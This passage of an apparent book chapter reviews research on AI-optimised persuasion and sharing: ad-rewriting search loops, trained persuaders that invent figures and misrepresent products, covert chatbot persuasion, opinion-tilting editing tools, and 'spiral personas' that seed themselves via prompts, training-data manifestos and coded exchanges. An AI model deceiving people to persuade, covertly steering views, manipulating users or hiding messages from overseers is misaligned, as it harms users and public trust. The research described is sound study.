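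Qian, Lei and colleagues built a loop for rewriting posts on X (*Designed to Spread*, 2025). Their scorer estimates the chance that one user will repost or reply to a message after seeing it from another user. It averages this chance over a target audience, assuming the message starts with whichever user would spread it best. The researchers trained the scorer on tweets by people who had discussed recent films or the 2024 Olympics.

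A second program selects changes to each message along six dimensions from marketing research, including emotion, practical value and storytelling. For example, it might prompt GPT-4 to add a lot of emotion and cut back on practical advice. GPT-4 rewrites the message, the scorer rates the result, and the program learns which instructions raise the score without changing the meaning much.

The rewritten texts scored 20.7% higher than the originals on average. Simply asking a language model to rewrite the messages raised the score by 14.0%, so the rest of the system added about a third of the total gain. The test used the 40 lowest-scoring messages from a sample of 200, and these probably had the most room for improvement.

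These gains are predictions by the same scorer that guided the rewriting. On held-out data, the scorer ranked a real interaction above a non-interaction about 90% of the time, but it could have done much of this by matching people to topics, such as film fans to film news. Meta's lower figure of 57% comes from the harder task of comparing two texts for the same ad, which is closer to what a search over wordings requires.

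Qian and colleagues also asked 100 X users whether they would be more likely to share an original post or its rewritten version. They chose the rewritten version 62.4% of the time across text and images, and 64.0% of the time for text alone. This is encouraging for the method, but the study didn't test a plain rewrite, which people might have liked just as much. Participants also only said what they would share, as in the laboratory studies of urban legends.

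The same lab published a different method in *From Latent Influence to Language* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, 2026). The method first searches for the combination of features that the lab's scorer rates highest for a given audience. One language model then translates these features into a plain description, and another rewrites the message to fit it. One rewritten ad, which promotes retirement planning to film fans, opens by comparing the subject to watching stressed characters run around without a plan.

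The new method raised the scorer's estimate of spread by 16.5% among film fans and 40.7% among people interested in SpaceX, compared with 4.5% and 12.0% for the earlier method. Fifty people active in film discussions on X preferred posts from the new method to those from the earlier one 64.3% of the time.

In one comparison, Lei and colleagues found that choosing the best of several plain rewrites raised the predicted score much more than making only one. A single rewrite raised the score by 0.6% for film fans and 2.7% for the SpaceX audience. Keeping the highest-scoring of six rewrites raised it by 8.0% for film fans, and keeping the highest-scoring of ten raised it by 23.8% for the SpaceX audience. The language model had no information about the audience in either case.

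With the full method, the predicted gain levelled off after about six to ten versions, although the researchers tried up to 100. If the versions were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 100 should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. The gain probably levelled off sooner because the versions were not independent. The researchers chose very different starting points first, so later ones increasingly resembled earlier ones.

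Trying more versions also tended to move the winning version further from the original message. The original retirement ad said that 89% of clients felt more confident within 30 days. The rewritten ad said that 89% felt "calmer and more confident", although the original statistic covered only confidence. The service was fictional, but a real company that ran this ad would be misreporting its survey.

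### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

El and Zou measured this kind of drift. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

A language model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then chose between them 20 times, each time playing a different character. The characters came from a collection of biographies, and the paper's examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

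The researchers compared two training methods. With *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to write messages more like the ones most of the audience chose. With *text feedback*, it also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. Text feedback produced slightly more wins on average.

After training, the models competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items for each task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for text feedback. The expected win rate for an untrained model against itself is 50%.

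| Task | Model | Contests won | Problem | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | +12% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
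| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% | +9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% | +16% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% | +40% |

The paper's headline 6.3% increase in sales means winning 56.3% of choices instead of 50%, and it comes from a different training method than the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported alongside it. The headline election figures combine one model's 4.9% gain in votes with the other model's rises in disinformation (22.3%) and populist language (12.5%). Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

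El and Zou count any figure that does not appear in the source as disinformation. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. Populist language includes phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which an honest candidate might also use.

The absolute rates are low, and some of the changes are too small to mean much. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 40%, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13, which could easily be chance. Its invented figures on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. Even a low rate could affect many people if a company sent out millions of messages.

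The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with short demographic profiles in place of the characters, and the trained models again won more often than they lost. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But invented figures in the campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

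One explanation for the increases is that the simulated audiences had no reason to check anything. A model that says a watch case is silicone, when the product description never mentioned silicone, may win a sale and faces no penalty. But winning does not require false claims, since Llama's social media posts did better with the audience while containing fewer invented figures. The experiment also doesn't show that false claims won the contests, because training changed the style of the messages too.

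El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people. Participants read pairs of pitches for 49 products and preferred those from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people, so the true uncertainty is larger than the paper suggests. El and Zou did not test the campaign statements or social media posts on people. They point out that real users know things from outside the experiment and might punish invented claims.

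If AI agents did people's shopping, simulated audiences would match real ones more closely. A seller could test its pitches on copies of the models that would read them, so *r* could be close to 1 and testing each extra version would help more. Researchers have already evolved messages to spread between AI agents.

### Rewritten titles on a live platform

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, has tested AI-written titles on real posts. In *RedOne 2.0*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than 75 kinds of social media task and deployed it on a platform with over 3 million users. The model suggested more engaging versions of post titles. The platform usually showed the suggestion to the person who wrote the post, but for some traffic it used the new title directly.

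The test ran for several weeks and covered millions of posts. *Advertiser value*, a measure of how much advertisers gain from the audience's quality and engagement, rose by 0.43%. Human reviewers classed 25.8% more of the titles as interactive, 12.9% more as authentic and 7.1% more as practical, and 11.9% fewer as vague. These are all relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates.

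The rise in interactive titles suggests that the model had learned to invite comments and shares, but Zhao and colleagues did not report how many the posts received. The training rewards they describe were for things like correct answers and good translations, not live clicks. So the test shows what happens when a platform deploys a rewriting model at scale, but not the full loop, in which readers' clicks would also train the model.

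Titles could also lose information. One user had written a warning about buying the wrong transport card for Osaka and Kyoto. The model turned it into a more general invitation to avoid pitfalls on a trip to the Kansai region, without mentioning the card. Zhao and colleagues describe this as optimising too much for engagement. The new title might well get more clicks but be less useful to someone about to buy a card.

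### From deliberate search to blind selection

Somebody chose the goal in all of these systems. Meta wanted clicks on its customers' ads, and El and Zou told the models which product to sell. In blind selection, by contrast, a version spreads without anyone picking it as the winner, as probably happened with the extra words in "Auld Lang Syne".

The distinction isn't clean, because people can choose a goal without choosing how to reach it. El and Zou never asked for invented death tolls, but the training process favored whatever features won contests, and some were false. A sponsor can still refuse to use the result. An advertiser on Facebook has to approve each version before it runs, and a company may reject an ad that gets clicks but would embarrass it.

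This control weakens once people start copying the message. Suppose 1,000 people share a sponsor's post that mentions its brand. Each sharer leads 0.8 others on average to share it, and one in twenty of those drops the brand name. The version without the name has an *R* of 1.1 because it looks less like an ad. The branded version dies out after about 4,200 people have shared it. By then about 170 people have dropped the name, and their version keeps spreading. The sponsor's search produced the original message, but the sponsor never chose the unbranded version and gains nothing from it.

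A deliberate search can also contribute to blind selection, because the model can pass successful phrases from one advertiser to another. Meta's scorer learned from ads by many businesses, and AdLlama then suggested text to thousands of others. A phrase that got clicks for a furniture shop could therefore reach a dentist who had never seen the shop's ad. Facebook users similarly carried successful phrases from one copied post to another, but a model can do this for every customer at once.

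The advertisers' choices and the public's clicks could then influence the next model. AdLlama had only one round of training, on human-written text. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the process with results from AI-written ads, so that the model can pick up new trends and perhaps discover some. After several rounds, certain phrases could become common across the platform because they kept drawing clicks, even though no advertiser or engineer had intended it.

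That last step is a conjecture. None of these experiments followed a message after people began copying it themselves, or tracked a phrase from one generation of a model to the next. Meta is well placed to do the second, since it has the ads, the click records and the successive models.

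## How much AI-written messages persuade and spread

Most research on AI persuasion measures whether readers changed their minds or, as in El and Zou's test with real participants, which of two pitches they preferred. An idea spreads only if readers then pass it on, and few experiments measure whether they do.

How readily people spread an idea can matter more than how persuasive the original message is. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100,000 people and convinces one in ten of an idea, creating 10,000 carriers. If each carrier convinces 0.2 others on average, and those people do the same, the idea ends up with 12,500 carriers. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would double that total, while raising the average from 0.2 to 0.9 would multiply it by eight, to 100,000.

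### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average to a model arguing for one side, and then rated the statement again. They moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

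Talking to GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. But Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interaction or tailoring was much more persuasive than a single generic message, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and how people use it.

The researchers also tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. In the first, Llama models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second used a scorer trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the scorer picked the best of at least 12 possible replies, which applies the search loop from ad writing to a conversation. The table shows how each method affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, along with two other comparisons.

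| Change | Model | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Llama | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Picking the best of 12 replies | Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's newer version instead of its older one | GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to make things up | Llama | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The first and last effects on persuasion could easily be due to chance. Using a scorer to pick replies raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less, leaving the scorer less to choose from. By comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points.

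Of eight strategies tested in the models' instructions, asking for facts and evidence worked best. It moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points.

Asking for facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. About 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, which is six or seven false claims. The average in their experiments was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one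 false claim.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer AI models with several groups of people. The models moved opinion by about 13 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

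The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

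The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters.

Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. This is some evidence against Mercier's view that people are hard to fool, although listeners would have struggled to check dozens of policy statistics during a 14-minute chat.

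The AI also increased donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and talking to the AI raised them by about 21 pence. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

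Most of the effect on opinion faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people for their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect was left after one month, so most of the fading probably happens early. Someone who has just changed their mind may have only a few weeks to convince anyone else before the effect fades.

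People persuaded by AI may not try very hard to persuade others. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that AI conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident. A person who has become unsure about immigration policy seems less likely to campaign on it than one who has become certain.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

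Researchers in these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that quietly argued against a user's view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use this chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

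Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

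The covert chatbot may have done badly mainly because people seldom bring up economic policy when they ask for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet. Covert influence seems to work better when the subject is unavoidable. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their views shifted towards the AI's position, even when the researchers warned them about the bias.

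An effect of one percentage point isn't negligible if a company can produce it in all its users at once, since it would change 500,000 answers among 50 million people. But the experiment lasted only eight weeks and covered one policy, so it's unclear whether the effect would grow, level off or fade.

### Do people like and share what AI writes?

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured reactions to messages as well as their persuasiveness. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans saw six posts, styled as tweets, in which cancer charities asked for donations. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the posts and people wrote the rest. Participants divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities, pressed "like", "neutral" or "dislike" on each post, and rated how persuasive it was.

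The AI's posts did better than the human posts on all three measures. In the first experiment, where the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, each AI post received 14.2% of the bonus on average and each human post 12.7%. In the second, where the human writers were members of the public competing for $10 prizes, each AI post received 13.3% on average and each human post 10.5%. With likes scored as 1 and dislikes as −1, the AI's posts averaged 0.64 in the first experiment and the human posts 0.54.

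Posts that people liked more also tended to get more donations, but the correlation was only about 0.3, so a writer who optimised for likes would often pick a different post from one who optimised for donations. Liking a post in a survey that asks for a reaction to every post is also much easier than sending it to friends.

A few experiments come closer to measuring sharing. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes one in which people were more willing to share arguments against their own side when they thought an AI had written them. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, says people are more open to the other side when the message comes from an AI.

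*Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih) describes a German study in which Laura König and colleagues asked 774 people to read a short nutrition text by ChatGPT. A label naming ChatGPT as the author had no significant effect on how willing they were to share it. About six in ten people shown the label said the text had named no source. Those who noticed the label were somewhat less willing to share the text, but they may already have differed from the others. Labels don't seem to weaken persuasion much either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

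### Small edits to many posts

AI can also affect which ideas spread even when no one is trying to persuade anyone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied tools that polish people's posts, such as one that LinkedIn offered for more than two years. They asked nine language models to improve human-written posts on contested subjects while preserving the meaning. Text classifiers then scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

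All the models tested tilted the posts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 shifted posts towards support for abortion, climate action, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, but away from atheism. More emphatic wording can't easily explain this, because it would make supporters' posts more supportive and opponents' posts more opposed. The direction of the tilt correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, so a company couldn't reliably predict it by questioning its model.

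To see what such edits might do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions form. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the opinions in their friends' posts. The weight on the starting opinion, *λ*, is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI edits every post so that

edited opinion = *m* × original opinion + (1 − *m*) × *ν*

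Here *ν* is the opinion the AI pulls towards, and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull. The effect is like giving everyone an extra friend who never changes their mind.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, *m* is 0.9 and *ν* is 1, so that one AI edit moves a neutral post from 0.50 to 0.55. If *λ* is 0.2, opinions eventually settle at about 0.64, nearly three times as far from the start as one edit would move them. The shift grows because people absorb the tilt from their friends' posts and then write new posts, which the AI tilts again. If people are more stubborn and *λ* is 0.5, opinions settle at about 0.55, which is about the same shift as a single edit produces. Whether small biases build up therefore depends on how stubborn people are, which varies by subject.

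In Sperber's terms, the editing tool is an attractor, because the same program rewrites many people's retellings and makes them drift the same way. The tilt in the text was measured, while the spread through a network comes from a model and simulations.

A platform can also create such a bias by accident. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind X's "Explain this post" button, which asks the chatbot Grok to add context to a post. Grok gave supportive context more often for posts opposing abortion than for posts defending abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions.

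### The limited-attention objection

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI-made misinformation were overblown. Falsehoods were already easy to produce, and there were far more of them than anyone could read. Low demand limited their influence, since most people get their news from a few familiar sources and only a small minority look for misinformation. More misinformation would mostly displace other content that the same minority would have read.

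The newer experiments undermine any claim that AI is bad at persuading, as Simon (2026) accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that their participants spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which is difficult to achieve outside a paid survey.

Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, considered both the cost of reaching voters and the chance that they would accept the message. Simon reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. AI makes writing almost free, but the campaign saves only a quarter to a half because it still has to pay to reach people.

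People may also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a study that asked Americans and Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them through a person or a chatbot. It reports that people reacted more negatively when the campaign used AI, and also when it tried to persuade them.

The objection is that AI mostly raises *p* in the formula *R* = *F* × *v* × *p*, the chance that someone who sees a message shares it. A new account still has few followers (*F*), and a ranking system may show its posts to hardly any of them (*v*). Better wording doesn't give a newcomer the large audience that trusted people and news organisations start with.

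This is a strong argument about the total amount of influence, but when attention is limited, a larger supply of posts also makes selection stricter. That can change which ideas spread even if people don't spend more time reading. Suppose a feed has room for 100 posts a day, and the supply of posts it could show grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The ranking system now picks the top 0.1% instead of the top 10%. If predicted engagement follows a bell curve, the average for posts in the feed rises from about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.4.

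Displacement can also do harm. People may end up worse off if a chatbot replaces a careful news report, but better informed if it replaces a misleading leaflet. Some AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

### The 2026 US midterms

Experiments before the midterms gave good reason to expect AI to affect elections. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which a short conversation moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar tests in Canada and Poland, about one person in ten changed their voting intention. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

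Two weeks after the November 2026 US elections, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. He pointed out that every campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology, so its effects should already have been visible if it worked in practice.

This supports the sceptics, but only weakly. Polls often miss the result by several points, so nobody would notice a shift of one or two points caused by AI. Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out.

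AI-made political ads are an especially poor test of how persuasive chatbots can be, because viewers can't argue with an ad. That back-and-forth made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 much more persuasive in the 2025 study. The number of AI-made ads, or the money spent on them, shows that supply has grown, which the sceptics never doubted. To show that the ads changed votes, researchers would need to randomly assign some areas to get AI-made ads and others to get ordinary ones with the same budget. If AI mainly lowers production costs, the two sets of areas should vote alike.

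### After several retellings

None of these experiments tracked an AI-optimised message as it passed through several people. König's study came closest, because the researchers also asked participants to draft a WhatsApp message summarising the nutrition text for a friend. However, that covers only one retelling, and participants did it on request.

A direct test could use chains of people, like the experiments on disgusting stories. Some chains would start with a message that AI had optimised for sharing, and others with an ordinary message on the same subject. Each participant would decide whether to pass the message on and could reword it, and the next would see only the previous person's version. Researchers could then measure how many people passed the message on and how much of the AI-optimised version remained.

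The AI's advantage might be lost the first time someone retells its message. In conversation, that advantage depended on making about 37 claims, and nobody will repeat that many to a friend. Someone who can remember five will pass on about five, whether they heard 37 from the AI at full speed or 12 from the AI held to human speed. A search for messages that people retell would probably favour something much shorter, such as the words "It Works", which helped a chain letter spread.

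AI could also make retelling unnecessary. A believer who explains an idea badly could send a friend to a chatbot that makes the full argument. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that ideologies currently lose members and change as people pass them on, and that very persuasive AI could remove many of these limits. Selection would then more reliably favour ideologies that push their holders to recruit. This argument is conjecture.

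## Ideas that spread through people and chatbots together

In 2025 some chatbot users began doing something close to this by posting prompts that made other people's chatbots argue for a set of mystical ideas about AI. Some of the people who used these prompts then posted their own. An idea that spreads this way needs both a person, who copies a short text from one place to another, and a language model, which expands it into a long, persuasive conversation with whoever pastes it in.

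### Lopez's report on spiral personas

A *persona* is the character that a language model plays in a conversation. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published in September 2025, the AI researcher Adele Lopez reported finding many personas that claimed to be self-aware, asked for rights for AI and kept returning to "the Spiral", a vague symbol of AI unity, consciousness and growth. They also shared smaller habits, such as using alchemical symbols and calling the loss of memory between chats an "ache". Lopez named them *spiral personas*. Almost all of them began in ChatGPT, probably with its GPT-4o model, though users often moved them to other companies' models later.

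Lopez spent about a month reading hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She then described a typical case in stages, each tied to a month of 2025:

- *April, the awakening.* A user reports that their chatbot has "awakened". In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a *seed*, a short prompt designed to bring out such a persona.
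- *May, the dyad.* The user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto. The user's old interests disappear from the account, and the chatbot writes most of the new posts. Users call the pair a "dyad".
- *June, the project.* The pair writes new seeds, starts a community or campaigns for AI rights. Some pairs make *spores*, which are files for recreating one particular persona, and many publish manifestos meant for the training data of future models.
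- *July, the Spiral.* The chatbot now writes nearly everything. Users paste replies back and forth so that two personas can talk, sometimes in code.
- *August, the recovery.* Activity falls after OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o. Other users had already recovered, most often after catching the chatbot in a blatant lie.

The timing varied a lot, and Lopez admitted arranging the stages partly to tell a clear story. In her follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), she estimated that about 30% of cases reached a project. One coded exchange she deciphered contained a publicity schedule of three posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week.

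This kind of sample can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. Lopez could only find people who posted in public, so she would have missed anyone who kept a similar persona private. The strongest predictors she noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but she had no comparison group, and forums about AI sentience may attract people who fit that description anyway. Her later estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 is rough for the same reasons.

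The harm is also uncertain. Lopez thought most cases were parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but a false belief doesn't necessarily make its holder worse off. The cases she found ranged from a persona that had prevented a suicide to one that had caused a suicide. Some users clearly suffered. One reader of her report described an episode from April to late June, with grandiose delusions and hardly any appetite, during which the reader broke an arm skateboarding and felt no pain.

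### The persona as a symptom

Lopez treated the persona as the thing that acts and spreads. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), the researcher Raymond Douglas argues instead that the replicator is the underlying pattern of text and ideas, which can exist in people, models and web pages. In this view, the persona results when a model takes up the pattern, much as a cough results when a person catches a cold.

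A persona can therefore be kind while the pattern behind it does harm. Suppose one seed produces a cold, scheming persona and another produces a gentle one that is afraid of being deleted. People will probably do more to help the gentle one, including reposting its seed, so that seed spreads even if its users lose sleep, friends and money. This can happen without anyone lying. The gentle persona may consistently express goodwill towards its user, and selection would favour its seed partly for that reason.

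Douglas concludes that we can't judge a pattern by how nice its personas are. This seems right, and an unpleasant persona might also do its user no harm, so someone has to measure what happens to the users.

### Four routes and how much harm each allows

Douglas then applies the trade-off between virulence and transmission to four ways these patterns can spread. The less a route depends on a healthy user, the more harm the pattern can do without slowing its spread.

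| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm the route should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting relationship | Weeks or months of conversation | Low, since a user in hospital stops talking to the chatbot |
| Public posting | Enough health to post seeds and win people over | Higher, though a visibly unwell user may persuade fewer people |
| Training data | One upload that a future model trains on | Higher still, since the user's later health makes no difference |
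| AI to AI | Nothing, once models exchange text directly | No limit set by harm to people |

On this view, a persona that gets someone to post all day should tend to be worse for them than one they talk to privately. Douglas points out that public posting complicates this, because a dramatic breakdown attracts attention and could help the pattern spread.

The last two rows show only that harm wouldn't hinder a pattern's spread. For selection to increase harm, something harmful would also have to help the pattern spread, and it's unclear what that would be when the user plays almost no part in spreading it. AI-to-AI spread also barely existed without human help in 2025. The personas Lopez saw "talking" mostly relied on two people to copy and paste their messages, so a pattern that incapacitated either person would have ended the conversation.

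The routes also differ in speed. Someone who posts a seed can see within a day whether anyone tried it. With a text aimed at training data, the writer has to wait for a company to train and release another model, which leaves time for very few rounds of selection.

There is some evidence that a small amount of text can influence what chatbots say. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, after which language models told users that it was a real disorder. But a chatbot with web search could have found those papers without having trained on them. A better way to isolate the effect of training is to check what a model writes when its prompt only alludes to a persona. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) does this for Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot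 in early 2023. It collects 4,536 fairy tales from 12 models, some written under Sydney's original leaked instructions, some under a prompt that relies on what the model learned about Sydney in training, and some with no persona. The same comparison would work for spiral personas.

### How much of the wave came from seeds

Lopez's later findings allow a rough estimate of how well the seeds themselves spread. Every case that began with somebody else's seed came from one earlier case. The share of cases that began this way therefore equals the average number of new cases each case produced.

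Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian account of an investigation by The Verge, reports that Lopez found most cases arose without a seed and that seeds did not always work. If so, each case led to fewer than 0.5 others on average (an *R* well below 1), and a wave of 10,000 cases would have needed more than 5,000 separate starts. Adevărul's *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie*, based on the same investigation, adds that many of the accounts had little or no audience.

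The true figure could be higher, because some cases that look spontaneous may involve users who read about awakened chatbots on Reddit and then asked leading questions in their own words. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the wave came from something already producing these personas in thousands of conversations, and the obvious candidate is GPT-4o.

Lopez tested this by asking each of several versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and 2025 the same question ten times. Mentions of spirals rose steadily until they were about ten times as common. Ten answers per version is a small sample, but the trend fits the timing of the wave, which began at the start of April 2025, just after an update on 27 March. ChatGPT officially gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April, slightly too late to have started the wave, though users said that memory strengthened the effect.

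### Douglas's predictions

Douglas made four predictions and expected the first to come true by late 2026. No published study seems to have tested any of them, so the discussion below relies on reports that journalists and Lopez made for other purposes.

The first prediction is that the pattern should split into distinct strains, each suited to a particular route, platform or kind of user. Douglas wrote that if the pattern still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, and that personas using many routes at once would count against the whole comparison with parasites. So far the evidence goes against the prediction. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), published in August, describes much the same mixture of AI consciousness, AI rights and the Spiral that Lopez found a year earlier. The pairs in her original report often combined several kinds of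 project, so one persona might spread seeds, found a community and write for future training data.

There are a few possible signs of specialisation. Adevărul mentions Patreon subscriptions to spiral material at $3 to $11 a month, a business that does best when followers stay well enough to keep paying. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that seems to have come from AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. Its imagery and route of spread differ from those of spiral texts, but nobody has shown that it descends from them, and agents could have produced it without any selection. Douglas also allowed that strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, which it has. That is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to disprove.

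Second, features that help the pattern spread, such as requests for continuity and for more seeds, should persist, while decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols should drift. The spirals have lasted, but researchers and journalists find cases by looking for them, so they would probably overlook a strain that had lost them. Douglas also considered that spirals might be useful to the pattern.

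The third prediction is that subtler versions should appear within months if companies or platforms suppress the pattern. Lopez had already seen users move to their own forums when moderators removed their posts, and some personas switch to coded messages. Știrile ProTV reports that newer models can still produce spiral themes but do so less readily. This could equally be evasion or the effect of a partly successful safety measure. To tell which, someone would have to show that the seeds in circulation had changed in ways that get past the new measures.

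Douglas was least sure of the last prediction, that harm would polarise, with mild cases becoming more common and severe ones continuing to appear. Lopez's sample can't test this, because the mild cases would mostly be private relationships that nobody posts about.

Douglas listed several reasons the predictions might fail even if the comparison is basically sound. People and models can combine pieces of different texts freely, so strains may not stay separate. A model can also reason about what would spread instead of waiting for selection to find it. Companies can change or withdraw the models the patterns depend on.

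### After GPT-4o's withdrawal

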